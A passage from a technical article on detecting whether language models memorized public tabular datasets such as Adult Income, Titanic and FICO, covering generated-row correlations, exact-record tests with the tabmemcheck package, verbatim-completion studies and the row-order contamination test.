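- Memorized rows: the model retained this person's row.
- The learned distribution: the model learned from Adult Income how often people like this do office work.
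- Transfer from similar data: it learned the pattern from other tables with similar columns, such as later censuses.
- General predictive skill: it knows enough about working life to make a sensible guess.

A single completion can't distinguish these explanations. Memorization of rows is unlikely to explain most of Adult Income, since neither model could reproduce random rows or final weights. Bordt and colleagues argue against transfer and general skill on the grounds that most tables have some columns that are uncommon or follow a pattern found in few other places. A model might guess an occupation from general experience, but it would have trouble doing well on every column.

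Through transfer and general skill, column names alone give a language model information about the values. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) had language models predict numbers under different sets of column names. Correct names reduced a percentage measure of error by about 5.5 points compared with the same names shuffled among the columns, and by about 9 points compared with names from an unrelated field. Those unrelated names were not significantly better than anonymous labels.

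*Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) studied YouTube comments on 20 films and pieces of music released between July and October 2025. The tested models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not have memorized these comments because their training data ended before the releases. The models had to estimate what share of comments were positive and which topics the comments discussed. Models given only basic facts about a film or song, and no comments, often came close to the real distribution.

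This weakens the argument from valid completions, particularly for newer models. A valid completion is still evidence that the model trained on the table when the column uses an odd code, such as Adult Income's, but it is much weaker evidence when the column is an ordinary one, such as occupation.

### Drawing whole rows

Bordt and colleagues also asked for complete rows without giving the model any values to start from. The prompt gave the names of the dataset and its columns, and the examples again came from other tables. When the table under test was one of the usual examples, they used OpenML Diabetes instead. Because the prompt included the column names, a good row shows that the model can fill in the columns, but not that it knew which columns the dataset had.

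The results depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters each choice of token. If the model assigns token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T it chooses that token with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at a low temperature makes a model overproduce common values. If a model has correctly learned that two-thirds of the people in a table are male, it writes "male" 67 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 73 percent at 0.7 and 97 percent at 0.2.

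Bordt and colleagues also plotted the longitude and latitude of rows that GPT-3.5 generated for California Housing. At very low temperatures, the locations clustered around the most common values. As the temperature rose, they spread out and looked more like the real data, but at very high temperatures some fell outside the dataset's range.

For their main comparison, Bordt and colleagues drew 1,000 rows per table from the model at a temperature of 0.7. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of columns. This is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. If the model has learned how the columns vary together, the correlations in its rows should resemble those in the real table.

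In the rows the models generated for California Housing and Kaggle Titanic, the correlations between columns matched those in the real data very well. For FICO they did not, although the models knew the column names and wrote correctly formatted rows. Bordt and colleagues suggest that the models may not have memorized the FICO data and perhaps never trained on all of it. A model that had only read about the dataset would produce the same result.

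Generated rows can match the correlations in a dataset without matching its joint distribution. Correlations compare two columns at a time and capture only linear relationships, so they can miss patterns that involve three columns. They also don't measure averages. Passengers in the generated Titanic rows were 28.8 years old on average, compared with 30.3 in the data. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the models get the most common values right surprisingly often but rarely get the finer details of a column's distribution.

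### Copied rows and copied values

A model could also match the correlations by reproducing real rows, so Bordt and colleagues checked how much of the generated text was already in the dataset. In the table below, "closest match" is the average number of values that a generated row shares with the most similar real row.

| Table | Model | Rows copied exactly | Closest match | Single values found in the data |
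|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML Diabetes | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 7.8 of 9 | 99.90% |
| OpenML Diabetes | GPT-4 | 53.3% | 7.3 of 9 | 99.94% |
| Adult Income | GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 13.3 of 15 | 99.74% |
| Adult Income | GPT-4 | 11.4% | 13.7 of 15 | 99.79% |
| California Housing | GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 3.1 of 10 | 99.53% |
| California Housing | GPT-4 | 10.4% | 4.4 of 10 | 99.64% |

When asked for random samples from OpenML Diabetes, both models produced rows that were exact copies of real patients' records more than half the time. Many of the other rows were close to real ones. GPT-3.5's rows matched a real row on an average of 7.8 of the nine values, so those that weren't exact copies must have matched on about 6.5. If the correlations in these rows are right, recall explains much of that accuracy.

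GPT-3.5 copied almost none of the California Housing rows. On average, a row it generated shared 3.1 values with the closest real row, about the same as the 3.07 that a real row shares with its closest match among the other real rows. The generated rows still had the right correlations, so GPT-3.5 could produce new rows that followed the table's patterns. Bordt and colleagues interpret this as learning without memorizing whole rows.

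The same comparison explains the high match on Adult Income. A typical real row shares 12.7 of its 15 values with its closest neighbour in the table, because most columns have only a few common values. A generated row can therefore share 13.3 values with a real one without being a copy. GPT-4 did copy about a tenth of its rows on both Adult Income and California Housing, mostly by repeating the first ten rows of each file.

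The last column of the table is harder to interpret. All but 0.47 percent of the values that GPT-3.5 generated for California Housing occur somewhere in the dataset. This means little for a feature such as housing age, because any reasonable whole number will be there. Median income is more informative because it has up to four decimal places, as in 3.4839, and an invented figure would often match none of the real ones. Even if all the values missing from the dataset were incomes, at least 95 percent of the generated incomes must occur in it.

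GPT-3.5 did not copy a single row of Adult Income, which Bordt and colleagues attribute to the final weight, a value the models consistently failed to reproduce. Yet by the same calculation, at least 96 percent of the weights it wrote must occur in the data, so it attached real weights to the wrong people. We can't tell from the figures how many different weights it used, so it may have repeated a few, such as those in the often-printed first rows.

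A model can therefore learn the joint distribution of the columns and still copy individual values from the file, which it combines in new ways. By Bordt and colleagues' definition, this is partly memorization, because a model that sampled from the true distribution of incomes would not be limited to figures in the table.

Stating the 1,000 IDs in the invented smoking table in order takes about 19,930 bits. If the IDs are all different, stating which ones occur, without saying whose they are, takes about 11,400 bits. A model that stored only the set of IDs would hold more than half of the 19,930 bits but might never write a correct row. Counting exact copies of rows is therefore an incomplete measure of memorization.

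If a model treated a table such as COMPAS in this way, it could also attach a real defendant's name to another person's criminal record.

### Knowing a distribution without being able to sample from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the assumption in the tests above that bad rows are a sign the model has not learned the distribution. It compared two ways of getting a distribution out of a chat model. One asks for a single sample many times. The other asks the model to describe the distribution in one reply, either by listing many examples or by giving the probabilities.

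The paper measured the error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. The error was 0.03 when the models described a distribution and between 0.43 and 0.52 when they sampled from it. Feedback, demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. *Sample What You Say* (2026) also found that prompts helped little, but that one to three hours of extra training on a graphics processor helped substantially.

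*BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with human behaviour, found a similar gap in most general-purpose models. Models trained specifically on behavioural data tended to show the opposite gap, and one of them, Centaur-70B, came second at simulating the human distribution and last at describing it. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compared generated answers with those of 2,000 people in the European Social Survey, and reported that writing several answers in one shared context can distort the relationships between them.

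So successful samples are better evidence than failed ones. GPT-3.5's California Housing rows had the right correlations despite these difficulties, so the model must have had some source for them. The failure on FICO is more ambiguous, because the models may not have known how its columns vary together, or may have known but been unable to use that knowledge when writing one row at a time.

### How well models know real populations

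Models that can learn the patterns in California Housing might also know similar patterns about the whole country. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, using ten large datasets on the US population that cover health, education, work, household finances, drug use, political views and arrests.

They built 169 tasks, each of which asks for a conditional distribution. In 75 of them there is one condition, such as how marijuana use depends on age. The other 94 have a yes-or-no outcome and between two and five conditions, such as how diabetes depends on age, sex, race and income. Plečko and colleagues used two kinds of prompt:

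- Question-answer prompting asks "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and offers lettered answers. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 and "no" 0.03, its estimate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25 percent.
- Likelihood prompting asks directly for the probability that a 16-year-old has used marijuana. The model chooses from ranges such as 0 to 5 percent, and the midpoint of the range is its estimate.

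The score depends on the distance D between the model's probabilities and those in the survey. D adds up the absolute differences over all possible answers and weights each group by its size. Leaving aside an allowance for sampling error in the survey, the score for a yes-or-no outcome is

S = 100 × max(0, 1 − D_model / min(D_uniform, D_majority))

D_uniform is the distance for someone who gives every answer the same probability. D_majority is the distance for someone who is certain that everybody gives the more common answer. A model scores zero unless its distance is smaller than both.

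For example, suppose 20 percent of every group has a disease. A model that predicts 30 percent is off by 0.1 on "yes" and 0.1 on "no", so its distance is 0.2. Predicting "no" with certainty would give a distance of 0.4, and predicting even odds would give 0.6. The model's score is 100 × (1 − 0.2/0.4), or 50. A prediction of 40 percent would score zero.

The best open models averaged 22 points with question-answer prompting on the tasks with one condition, and 17 on the others. Likelihood prompting raised these scores to 41 and 33. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, did better than the open models on a subset of 63 of the harder tasks, but they still did not do well. Someone who knew only the overall rate of each outcome and gave it for every group would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues note that if they had set the zero point at that score, every model would have scored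 close to zero.

These scores are low partly because the scoring rule is strict. When an outcome is rare, saying that nobody has it is already nearly right. If 2 percent of people have used a drug, a model that says 4 percent gets zero. But the comparison with the overall rate doesn't depend on where zero is set, and it shows that the models' estimates for particular groups were no better, on average, than giving every group the correct overall rate.

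Plečko and colleagues also looked for other explanations. Caution about sensitive subjects was at most a small factor, since most models did only slightly better on tasks that mentioned neither sex nor race. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on 2,500 short stories about people drawn from a drug-use survey, with each person's survey answers worked into the text. With likelihood prompting, Llama improved on six of the ten tasks with one condition and Mistral on three, but neither improved on any of the 33 tasks with more conditions. A second survey gave similarly inconsistent results. Apparently, training on text that contains the right rows does not always teach a model the conditional distributions, at least with this many people and this amount of training.

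### One copied file or a whole population

The two sets of results need not contradict each other, because they concern different distributions. Bordt and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce patterns in particular files that people have copied, printed and analysed many times. Plečko and colleagues tested models' knowledge of the characteristics of the US population in recent surveys. A model could learn the patterns in a file from repeated copies of it, but to learn the characteristics of the population it would have to combine scattered statistics and descriptions, many of them out of date.

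The standards differed too. A model can reproduce the correlation between income and house prices and still be ten points off when it estimates a rate for a particular group, which is enough to score zero on many of Plečko and colleagues' tasks. Scores also depended on how the model was asked, and nearly doubled with likelihood prompting.

Some of the population results fit the idea that models learn what people publish often. Models scored best on arrests, census data, university degrees and occupations, and for three of these four, the agencies post the detailed statistics on their websites. Plečko and colleagues found no sign that models had memorized the benchmark's questions, but they checked only two models, looking for a link between high scores and confident answers. This check would not rule out that a model answered with rates it had learned from a published table.

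If the models know this little about real populations, general predictive skill is a less convincing explanation for the matches on California Housing and Titanic. A model that has trouble with diabetes rates by age and income would probably not get the correlations between ten columns of housing data right from world knowledge alone. It is therefore more likely that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned these patterns from the datasets themselves, or from analyses of them. This evidence is indirect, since Plečko and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which wrote the matching rows.

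The argument may also become weaker as models improve. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) reports a finding by Barr and colleagues that GPT-4o could generate clinical tables without examples and get the statistics within each column, the marginal distributions, right. Models showed the same order of difficulty on the comments that Guo and colleagues collected. They did best on marginal distributions, worse on conditional ones and worst on joint ones, even when they were given the comments.

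*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) built artificial populations for small areas of Colorado and Mississippi from survey answers generated by GPT and Gemini models. In Mississippi, the geographical pattern of poor health had a correlation with the reference data of 0.87 for Gemini, 0.86 for GPT and 0.83 for a population built from a real health survey. For health insurance there, the real survey was more accurate.

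These populations also used fitted totals, so the pattern may not come entirely from the models. But if newer models can produce realistic survey answers from world knowledge, realistic rows from a public table are weaker evidence that a model trained on that table.

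## Asking for exact records

A model can write realistic rows without having memorized any real ones, so Bordt and colleagues added four tests that each require the model to reproduce part of the CSV file character for character. They ran the tests at a temperature of 0, so the model always gave its most probable continuation.

They also released the tests as tabmemcheck, a free Python package. A user needs only a model and a CSV file, according to the package's page on PyPI (the public archive for Python software), *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Data*. One command runs all the tests and prints a short report.

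The tests require a file whose rows aren't all copies of one another. Three of the tests prompt the model for what comes next in the file, so the file needs one standard version with a fixed order. The fourth needs a column whose values are nearly unique.

### The four tests

In the header test, the model gets the column names and the first few rows and has to continue the file. Bordt and colleagues cut the file at a random point in its second, fourth, sixth or eighth row, often in the middle of a word. One prompt for Adult Income breaks off at "Handlers-cleane", and the reply begins with "rs". The worked examples in the prompt come from other tables. The model passes if the best of its four attempts gets at least the next row right. This threshold hardly mattered, because models completed either many rows or none.

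The row completion test gives the model a run of consecutive rows from a random place in the file, and the model must write the next row exactly. In a prompt for Kaggle Titanic, the run has 15 passengers and ends with number 627, the Rev. Charles Leonard Kirkland, so the model has to supply number 628. In this test, the worked examples come from other parts of the same file. That would spoil a test of metadata, but it does little harm here because other passengers' rows normally contain no information about the missing row.

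Some files list their rows in an order that can make the next row partly predictable. In California Housing, for example, the first rows are all districts near San Francisco Bay, with almost the same longitude and latitude. The tabmemcheck package can check for this by trying to predict a column's values from the rows above. If the rows are independent, this prediction cannot do better than guessing the column's average.

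In the feature completion test, the model gets every value in a random row except one, which it must fill in. The missing value comes from a nearly unique column, such as the passenger's name in Kaggle Titanic or the final weight in Adult Income. This test doesn't depend on row order, because the other values identify the record.

The first token test uses the same prompts as row completion but scores only the first token of the answer. In Adult Income, this token is the beginning of the person's age. Because the rows of the file are in random order, a model that has not memorized them can do no better on average than always guessing the most common token. For files with some order, Bordt and colleagues compared the model with conventional classifiers that predict the token from the rows above.

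The first token test doesn't work on every table. Each row of Kaggle Titanic begins with a running number, so a model can predict how the next row starts without having memorized the table. On California Housing and Wine, conventional methods already get 95 percent right, so a model that had memorized the data could score only slightly higher.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced

These results describe two models that OpenAI has since replaced. Both passed the header test on every table in the study that was freely available online before 2021. In one run, GPT-4 wrote seven consecutive rows of Adult Income without a mistake, including each row's final weight. Even the most common weight occurs in only about one row in 2,500, so the chance of guessing all seven weights is less than one in 10²³.

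Neither model passed on FICO, Spaceship Titanic or Pneumonia. The results for random rows and single values were more varied:

| Table | Missing value | Rows, GPT-3.5 | Rows, GPT-4 | Values, GPT-3.5 | Values, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle Titanic | Name | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| OpenML Diabetes | Family-history score | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
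| Iris | – | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | – | – |
| Wine | Malic acid | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 |
| Adult Income | Final weight | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California Housing | Median income | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
| FICO | Age of oldest account | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 |
| Spaceship Titanic | Name | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 |

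The contrast between OpenML Diabetes and Adult Income is the most informative. The family-history scores in the diabetes table have three decimal places, and the number of distinct scores is 67 percent of the number of rows. For the final weights in Adult Income, the proportion is almost the same, at 66 percent. But GPT-4 supplied 243 of 250 scores and none of the weights. Bordt and colleagues conclude that both models had essentially memorized all of Kaggle Titanic, OpenML Diabetes, Wine and Iris. Given only the first few lines of Iris, GPT-4 could write out the entire file.

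On OpenML Diabetes, GPT-3.5 got 95 percent of the family-history scores right but only 7 percent of the rows. This is probably because it could recall a patient's record when given most of the values but often could not recall which patient came next in the file. Small errors can't account for the gap. If the model got each of the nine values in a row right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would still complete more than 60 percent of rows.

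The first token test on Adult Income also showed no sign of memorization. GPT-4 got 68 of 250 tokens right, or 27 percent, and GPT-3.5 got 24 percent. Always guessing the most common token would have scored 26 percent. On OpenML Diabetes, GPT-4 scored 38 percent, compared with 25 percent for the best conventional method, and on Iris it scored 96 percent, compared with 50 percent.

These results set only a rough limit on how much of Adult Income GPT-4 could recite. If it had memorized a tenth of the rows, it should have got about 18 more first tokens right than by guessing, which would probably have been noticeable. The row completion test can detect smaller amounts, but even if GPT-4 could complete 1.2 percent of the rows (about 390), it would still score 0 out of 250 about one time in twenty.

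### Why the first rows and not the others

GPT-4 could recite the top of the Adult Income dataset but could not complete a single random row further down. Bordt and colleagues suggest this is probably because so many notebooks print the first rows. If the training text contained 100 full copies of a file and 2,000 notebooks that print its first five rows, those five rows would appear 2,100 times and every other row 100 times.

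Filtering the training text could widen the gap. Developers often remove duplicate documents, which could reduce many identical copies of a CSV file to one. Notebooks that print the same rows among different code would be more likely to be kept. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI has not published the training data.

GPT-4's wrong answers also fit the explanation. In one run of 25 requests for final weights from Adult Income, it answered more than once with 234721 and 209642, the weights in the fourth and eighth rows of the file. GPT-4 had memorized these weights but attached them to the wrong people. This may also explain why nearly all the weights in its generated rows were real.

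The size of the table also seems to matter. The four tables that GPT-4 could reproduce at random positions all have fewer than 1,000 rows, while Adult Income's training file has 32,561 and California Housing has 20,640. Small tables are easy to print in full or paste into a tutorial, which exposes a model to every row.

But a small table is not always memorized in full. The diabetes table from the scikit-learn library has only 442 patients. Both models passed the header test on it, but neither completed any of 250 random rows. Programmers usually load this table with a single command from the library, so most code that uses it contains none of the data. Those who print any of it often print the first few rows.

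Passing the header test proves very little about the rest of the file. Ten rows are 0.03 percent of Adult Income's training file, and a model could have memorized them from notebooks without training on the complete table.

### Open models

Bordt and colleagues also ran the header and row completion tests on five models with public weights. Four of them, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen1.5 72B, passed the header test on Kaggle Titanic, Adult Income, OpenML Diabetes and Iris. All of these but Qwen also passed it on Wine. The fifth model, the much smaller OLMo 7B, did not clearly pass the header test on any table.

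All five models could complete random rows of Iris, but the only other clear pass was Gemma 2's on Kaggle Titanic. Llama 3.1 405B, which has fifteen times as many parameters as Gemma 2, had an ambiguous result on that table. Larger models tend to memorize more, but size alone evidently doesn't determine which tables a model can recite. The developers' choice of training text probably matters too.

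The result can also depend on how the model handles prompts. The tabmemcheck prompts for chat models were written for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For other models, the package's PyPI page recommends testing the base version, which has not yet been trained to hold conversations and simply continues the text it gets. In one example on the page, Llama 2 70B gets the column names and first four rows of Iris and part of the fifth, then completes that row and writes the next nine without a mistake.

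### How many correct answers count as evidence

Some correct completions are easy to guess. In one run on FICO, GPT-4 completed one of 25 rows exactly, but that row was almost all −9s, and the file contains many identical rows. Bordt and colleagues point out that completing it is not evidence of memorization. The model may have copied it from the prompt, since a prompt with 15 rows of FICO will often include a row of −9s.

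About 5.6 percent of the rows in FICO are duplicates. In the feature completion test on FICO, GPT-4 correctly filled in 14 of 250 missing values, also 5.6 percent. Bordt and colleagues don't comment on this, but rows filled with −9 likely explain both figures. If every other number in a row is −9, the missing one probably is too.

Bordt and colleagues built two tables from a 2022 US Census Bureau survey. Nobody had posted these files, so a model could not have memorized them, but GPT-3.5 still filled in 2 of 25 occupations correctly on each table. A model can get this many right by guessing, because some occupations are common and a person's education and age narrow down the possibilities.

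Two correct final weights out of 250 in Adult Income would, by contrast, be fairly strong evidence of memorization, even though that rate is a tenth of the success rate on occupations. Someone who always guessed the most common weight would expect 0.1 correct answers in 250 tries and would get two or more only about 0.5 percent of the time.

Bordt and colleagues judged each table by hand, considering both the counts and the structure of the data, rather than setting a numerical threshold. On Iris, for example, GPT-3.5 got 35 of 136 rows correct, and they called this result ambiguous because so many of the flowers have nearly the same measurements. This approach is sensible, but another researcher could judge the same results differently.

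*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* accounts for predictability more systematically, but its method requires access to the model's probabilities. It compares the probability of a completion after its real prompt with its average probability after thousands of unrelated prompts from the training data. A ratio near one means that the model is about as likely to write the completion after an unrelated prompt as after the real one.

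The ratio was 2.9 for the ending of "a tributary to Saginaw Bay" and 3,358 for "misguided members of the Autonomie Club". For the largest models tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that earlier methods counted as memorized were common ones. The cutoff still has to be chosen, and the paper notes that its own cutoff does not guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

A row of −9s would probably get a low ratio in a model trained on many such rows, and a recited final weight would get a high one. For tables, then, the simplest precaution is to ask for a value that nobody could guess, as in the feature completion test.

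### Why a failed test proves little

Bordt and colleagues say a test has high significance if a model is very unlikely to pass it without memorization, and high power if it usually detects memorization where there is some. They consider their tests highly significant but say they can conclude little about their power, because a model may have memorized a table that no one has found the right prompt to extract.

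GPT-3.5 could fill in 237 of 250 family-history scores in OpenML Diabetes, which suggests that it had memorized the table. But it scored only 17 percent on the first token test, below the 25 percent that a conventional method could reach, and its 18 complete rows were ambiguous evidence. Anyone who had run only these last two tests might have concluded that GPT-3.5 had not memorized the table.

Asking for exact records can miss memorization in several other ways. The model may have trained on a copy of the table with its rows in a different order, so a correct "next row" would count as wrong. It may have learned rounded figures where the researcher's copy has four decimal places, or single values without their combinations. Silvestri and colleagues also found that these tests miss exposure in smaller models.

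So when a model fails on FICO, it may never have trained on the file, it may have trained on the file without retaining the rows, or it may have retained some rows that these prompts did not bring out. Bordt and colleagues suggest that the registration requirement may have kept FICO out of the training data, but they also mention the other possibilities.

### Can a model complete text that it never trained on?

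An apparent weakness in the argument from a passed test is the assumption that a model can't complete a long text word for word unless that text was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training models from scratch, removing from the training data text that the models could complete, and training again.

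Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it wrote the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the training data, and a new model trained on the remaining data still completed 40 percent of them.

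They also tried deleting text that only partly overlapped with the passages. When they removed every stretch that shared 20 consecutive tokens with any passage, the new model completed 8 percent of the passages. It completed 2.6 percent when the threshold was 10 tokens and 1.1 percent when it was five. The five-token filter removed almost a third of the training data, and the model could still complete more than 1,600 of the original passages.

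In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the version of the experiment that deletes only exact occurrences, using a newer model and more training data. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, an open model, on 210 billion tokens after replacing all occurrences of 1,000 passages that the original model could complete. The retrained model completed 74.4 percent of these passages.

If these results carried over to tables, GPT-4's 222 correct rows of Kaggle Titanic would not show that it had trained on them. A natural objection is that a model can reconstruct predictable text but not a ticket number or a medical measurement. One way to test this is to look at the passages that a model could still complete after they were deleted from its training data.

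Most of the passages were boilerplate. Bordt and Pawelczyk's examples include software licences and a genealogy site's standard invitation to "grow your tree". Many passages in the first experiment came from pages about surnames or study guides, where a website repeats the same sentences with a different name each time. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a few of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of each. After the strictest filtering, most of the remaining passages were lists that anyone could continue, such as the alphabet and the ten times table.

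Some of the examples look more like data. One begins with the area of Wampsville, New York, in square miles, and the model supplies the area in square kilometres, which is just a conversion. Another lists US presidents with their terms of office, information that appears in many other documents.

The example closest to a table row is an entry for a garden plant. The prompt gives the plant's name, type, native range and climate zone, and the model correctly writes that it grows to between 1 and 1.5 feet. Though specific, this height falls within a narrow range of plausible heights for a small perennial, and entries for varieties of the same plant could easily repeat it. None of the examples that Liu and colleagues print requires the model to supply an arbitrary number found in only one document, but the sample is too small to prove that there were no such cases.

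The results on unseen tables support the reply more directly. GPT-4 completed none of 250 rows of Spaceship Titanic and two of 250 names. On a small table of intensive-care patients that Bordt and colleagues had compiled themselves, neither model filled in any of 25 glucose levels. Models therefore got unpredictable values right less than 1 percent of the time on tables they had not seen, compared with 97 percent for GPT-4 on OpenML Diabetes.

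A second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows where the reply needs a qualification. They took recent texts that the models could not have trained on, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a blog post about a quantum computer. They created as many as 2,000 damaged versions of each text, replacing many of the tokens with random ones in some versions and changing the case of letters in others. They then briefly trained existing models on only the damaged versions.

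Several of the models learned to write the original text, although no version they were trained on contained a long stretch of it. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one text verbatim after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random. The texts were not predictable in advance, so when a model reproduces a high-entropy text, that alone does not guarantee that an exact copy was in its training data.

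But the damaged versions together contained all the information in the original. The same can happen with tables. A popular dataset has copies with different spacing, different column orders or each value written out as "Age = 39", and a model could learn a record from these and then write it in the standard format. So if a model can reproduce unpredictable values, it trained on information about those rows in some form, but not necessarily on the exact file.

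That difference matters in a dispute over whether a developer copied a particular file. It matters much less for benchmarks or privacy, because a model that can recite a patient's record has the same advantage on a test and exposes the patient in the same way, whatever format it learned the record from. The record also still counts as memorized, since the model could not have produced the values from knowledge of the true distribution alone.

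### The patterns across tables

The tables fall into four groups based on the record tests and the earlier results on metadata and generated rows. The table below summarizes GPT-4's results. "Correlations" refers to whether the rows it generated had the right relationships between columns.

| Pattern | Tables | Column names | Correlations | First rows | Random records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | FICO | Yes | No | No | No |
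| Knowledge and first rows | scikit-learn diabetes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Knowledge, learning and first rows | Adult Income, California Housing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All three | Kaggle Titanic, OpenML Diabetes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We can infer that GPT-4's training data included text about the FICO dataset, but there is no evidence that it included the rows. A good score at predicting credit risk therefore isn't necessarily suspect. It also doesn't prove skill on unseen data, because the failed tests can't rule out that the file was in the training data.

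On the scikit-learn table, GPT-4 comes close to the theoretical case of a model that can recite a few rows without having learned how the columns vary together. A researcher can infer that it trained on text containing the top of the table, such as a notebook. The mismatch in the correlations is weaker evidence, partly because the dataset circulates in two versions, one with the original measurements and one with rescaled values.

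GPT-4 had clearly memorized the first rows of Adult Income and California Housing, and it could reproduce patterns from the rest of each table. Recall of individual answers probably explains little of a good score on randomly chosen rows. But GPT-4 may have learned the patterns partly from the rows a researcher later tests it on, which would give it an advantage it would not have on a new survey.

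A researcher should assume that GPT-4 could recall the answer to any test question from Kaggle Titanic or OpenML Diabetes. Its scores on these tables are therefore not a valid measure of how well it predicts. The correct correlations are also weaker evidence of learning here, since rows copied from memory would produce them too.

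## Comparing the probabilities a model assigns

A model can retain part of a record without being able to recite it. In the invented smoking table, a model with no information about a person's six-digit ID gives the right ID a probability of one in a million. If training raised that probability to one in a thousand, the model would still almost never write the ID, and would probably score zero on a completion test. But encoding the ID using the model's probabilities would take about 10 bits instead of 20, so the model would hold about half the information in the ID.

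A researcher who can read token probabilities can measure such changes without having the model generate anything. The model processes a text that already contains the real value, and the researcher looks up the probability it gave each token. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but companies that only sell access to a model often withhold some or all of the probabilities.

A high probability alone is not evidence of memorization, so researchers compare it with the probability the model assigns to the same rows in a different order, to the same value after a different row, or to rows that were not in the training data. None of these comparisons directly tests whether the model knows the metadata. In a well-matched comparison, both sides have the same column names and legal values, so knowing them helps the model equally with both.

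### The order of the rows

The rows of Adult Income are in random order, so the published order is no more likely than any other under the data's distribution. Statisticians call such rows exchangeable. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a test on this property. If a model gives the published order a higher probability than shuffled versions of the same rows, it must have learned the order from the file or a copy of it.

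A thousand distinct rows can be arranged in 1,000! ways, so specifying the published order takes log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,500. Learning the distribution of the rows gives a model none of this information.

The basic test has three steps:

1. Calculate the log probability of the whole file in its published order.
2. Shuffle the rows m times and calculate the log probability of each shuffled file.
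3. Count the shuffled files that are more probable than the published one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1) / (m + 1).

When the model assigns each of 99 shuffles a lower probability than the published file, the p-value is 0.01. If the model had no exposure to the file, the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value this low would be 1 percent. This holds even if the model is bad at predicting the rows or assigns oddly high probabilities to some orders, such as those that put duplicates next to each other.

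The basic test can't produce a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into blocks of consecutive rows and shuffle only within each block. The score of block i is

sᵢ = log p(block i in published order) − average log p(block i shuffled)

A t-test then checks whether the average score is above zero. This version can produce very small p-values with a few dozen shuffles per block, but its guarantee is approximate and requires the rows to be independent draws from one distribution.

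To see how much exposure the test needs, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 examples. The seven test sets inserted ten or more times all had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ in the block version of the test. The three inserted once had p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test did not detect them. In a further experiment, some test sets were detectable at two copies, but the practical threshold was around four.

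They found little evidence of contamination when they tested LLaMA 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two older models on eight public benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions, which they warn is borderline given how many tests they ran. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the test to models of about the same size but found contamination on several multilingual benchmarks in every model except the base version of Gemma 7B.

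One possible reason for the difference is that some of these benchmarks are not exchangeable. XQuAD, for example, asks several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, a model may assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders without having trained on it. The result for the Gemma base model is some evidence against this explanation, because that model should have done the same.

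Tables can have the same problem. Almost any competent model would assign a higher probability to the published order of the rows in Kaggle Titanic or California Housing than to other orders. A researcher could remove the sequential passenger numbers from Titanic, but the order of the districts in California Housing is itself informative. Adult Income is a much better candidate.

On an exchangeable table, a low p-value is evidence of memorization, because knowing the true distribution would not reveal the order of the rows in the file. It doesn't show how much the model retained. The basic test could flag a model that had memorized only the first ten rows of Adult Income from notebooks, but the block version probably wouldn't. If one block has a high score and the others score zero, the t-statistic is exactly 1 however high that score is, and with 50 blocks the p-value is 0.16. A very low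 p-value in the block version therefore suggests that the model's exposure extended well beyond the top of the file.

The test can also miss memorization. A model that memorized each record but not the order of the records, as GPT-3.5 largely seemed to have done with OpenML Diabetes, would not be expected to give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The same is true of a model trained on a reshuffled copy. The test doesn't measure learning either, since a model could predict every column perfectly and still give both orders the same probability.

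### The same value after other rows

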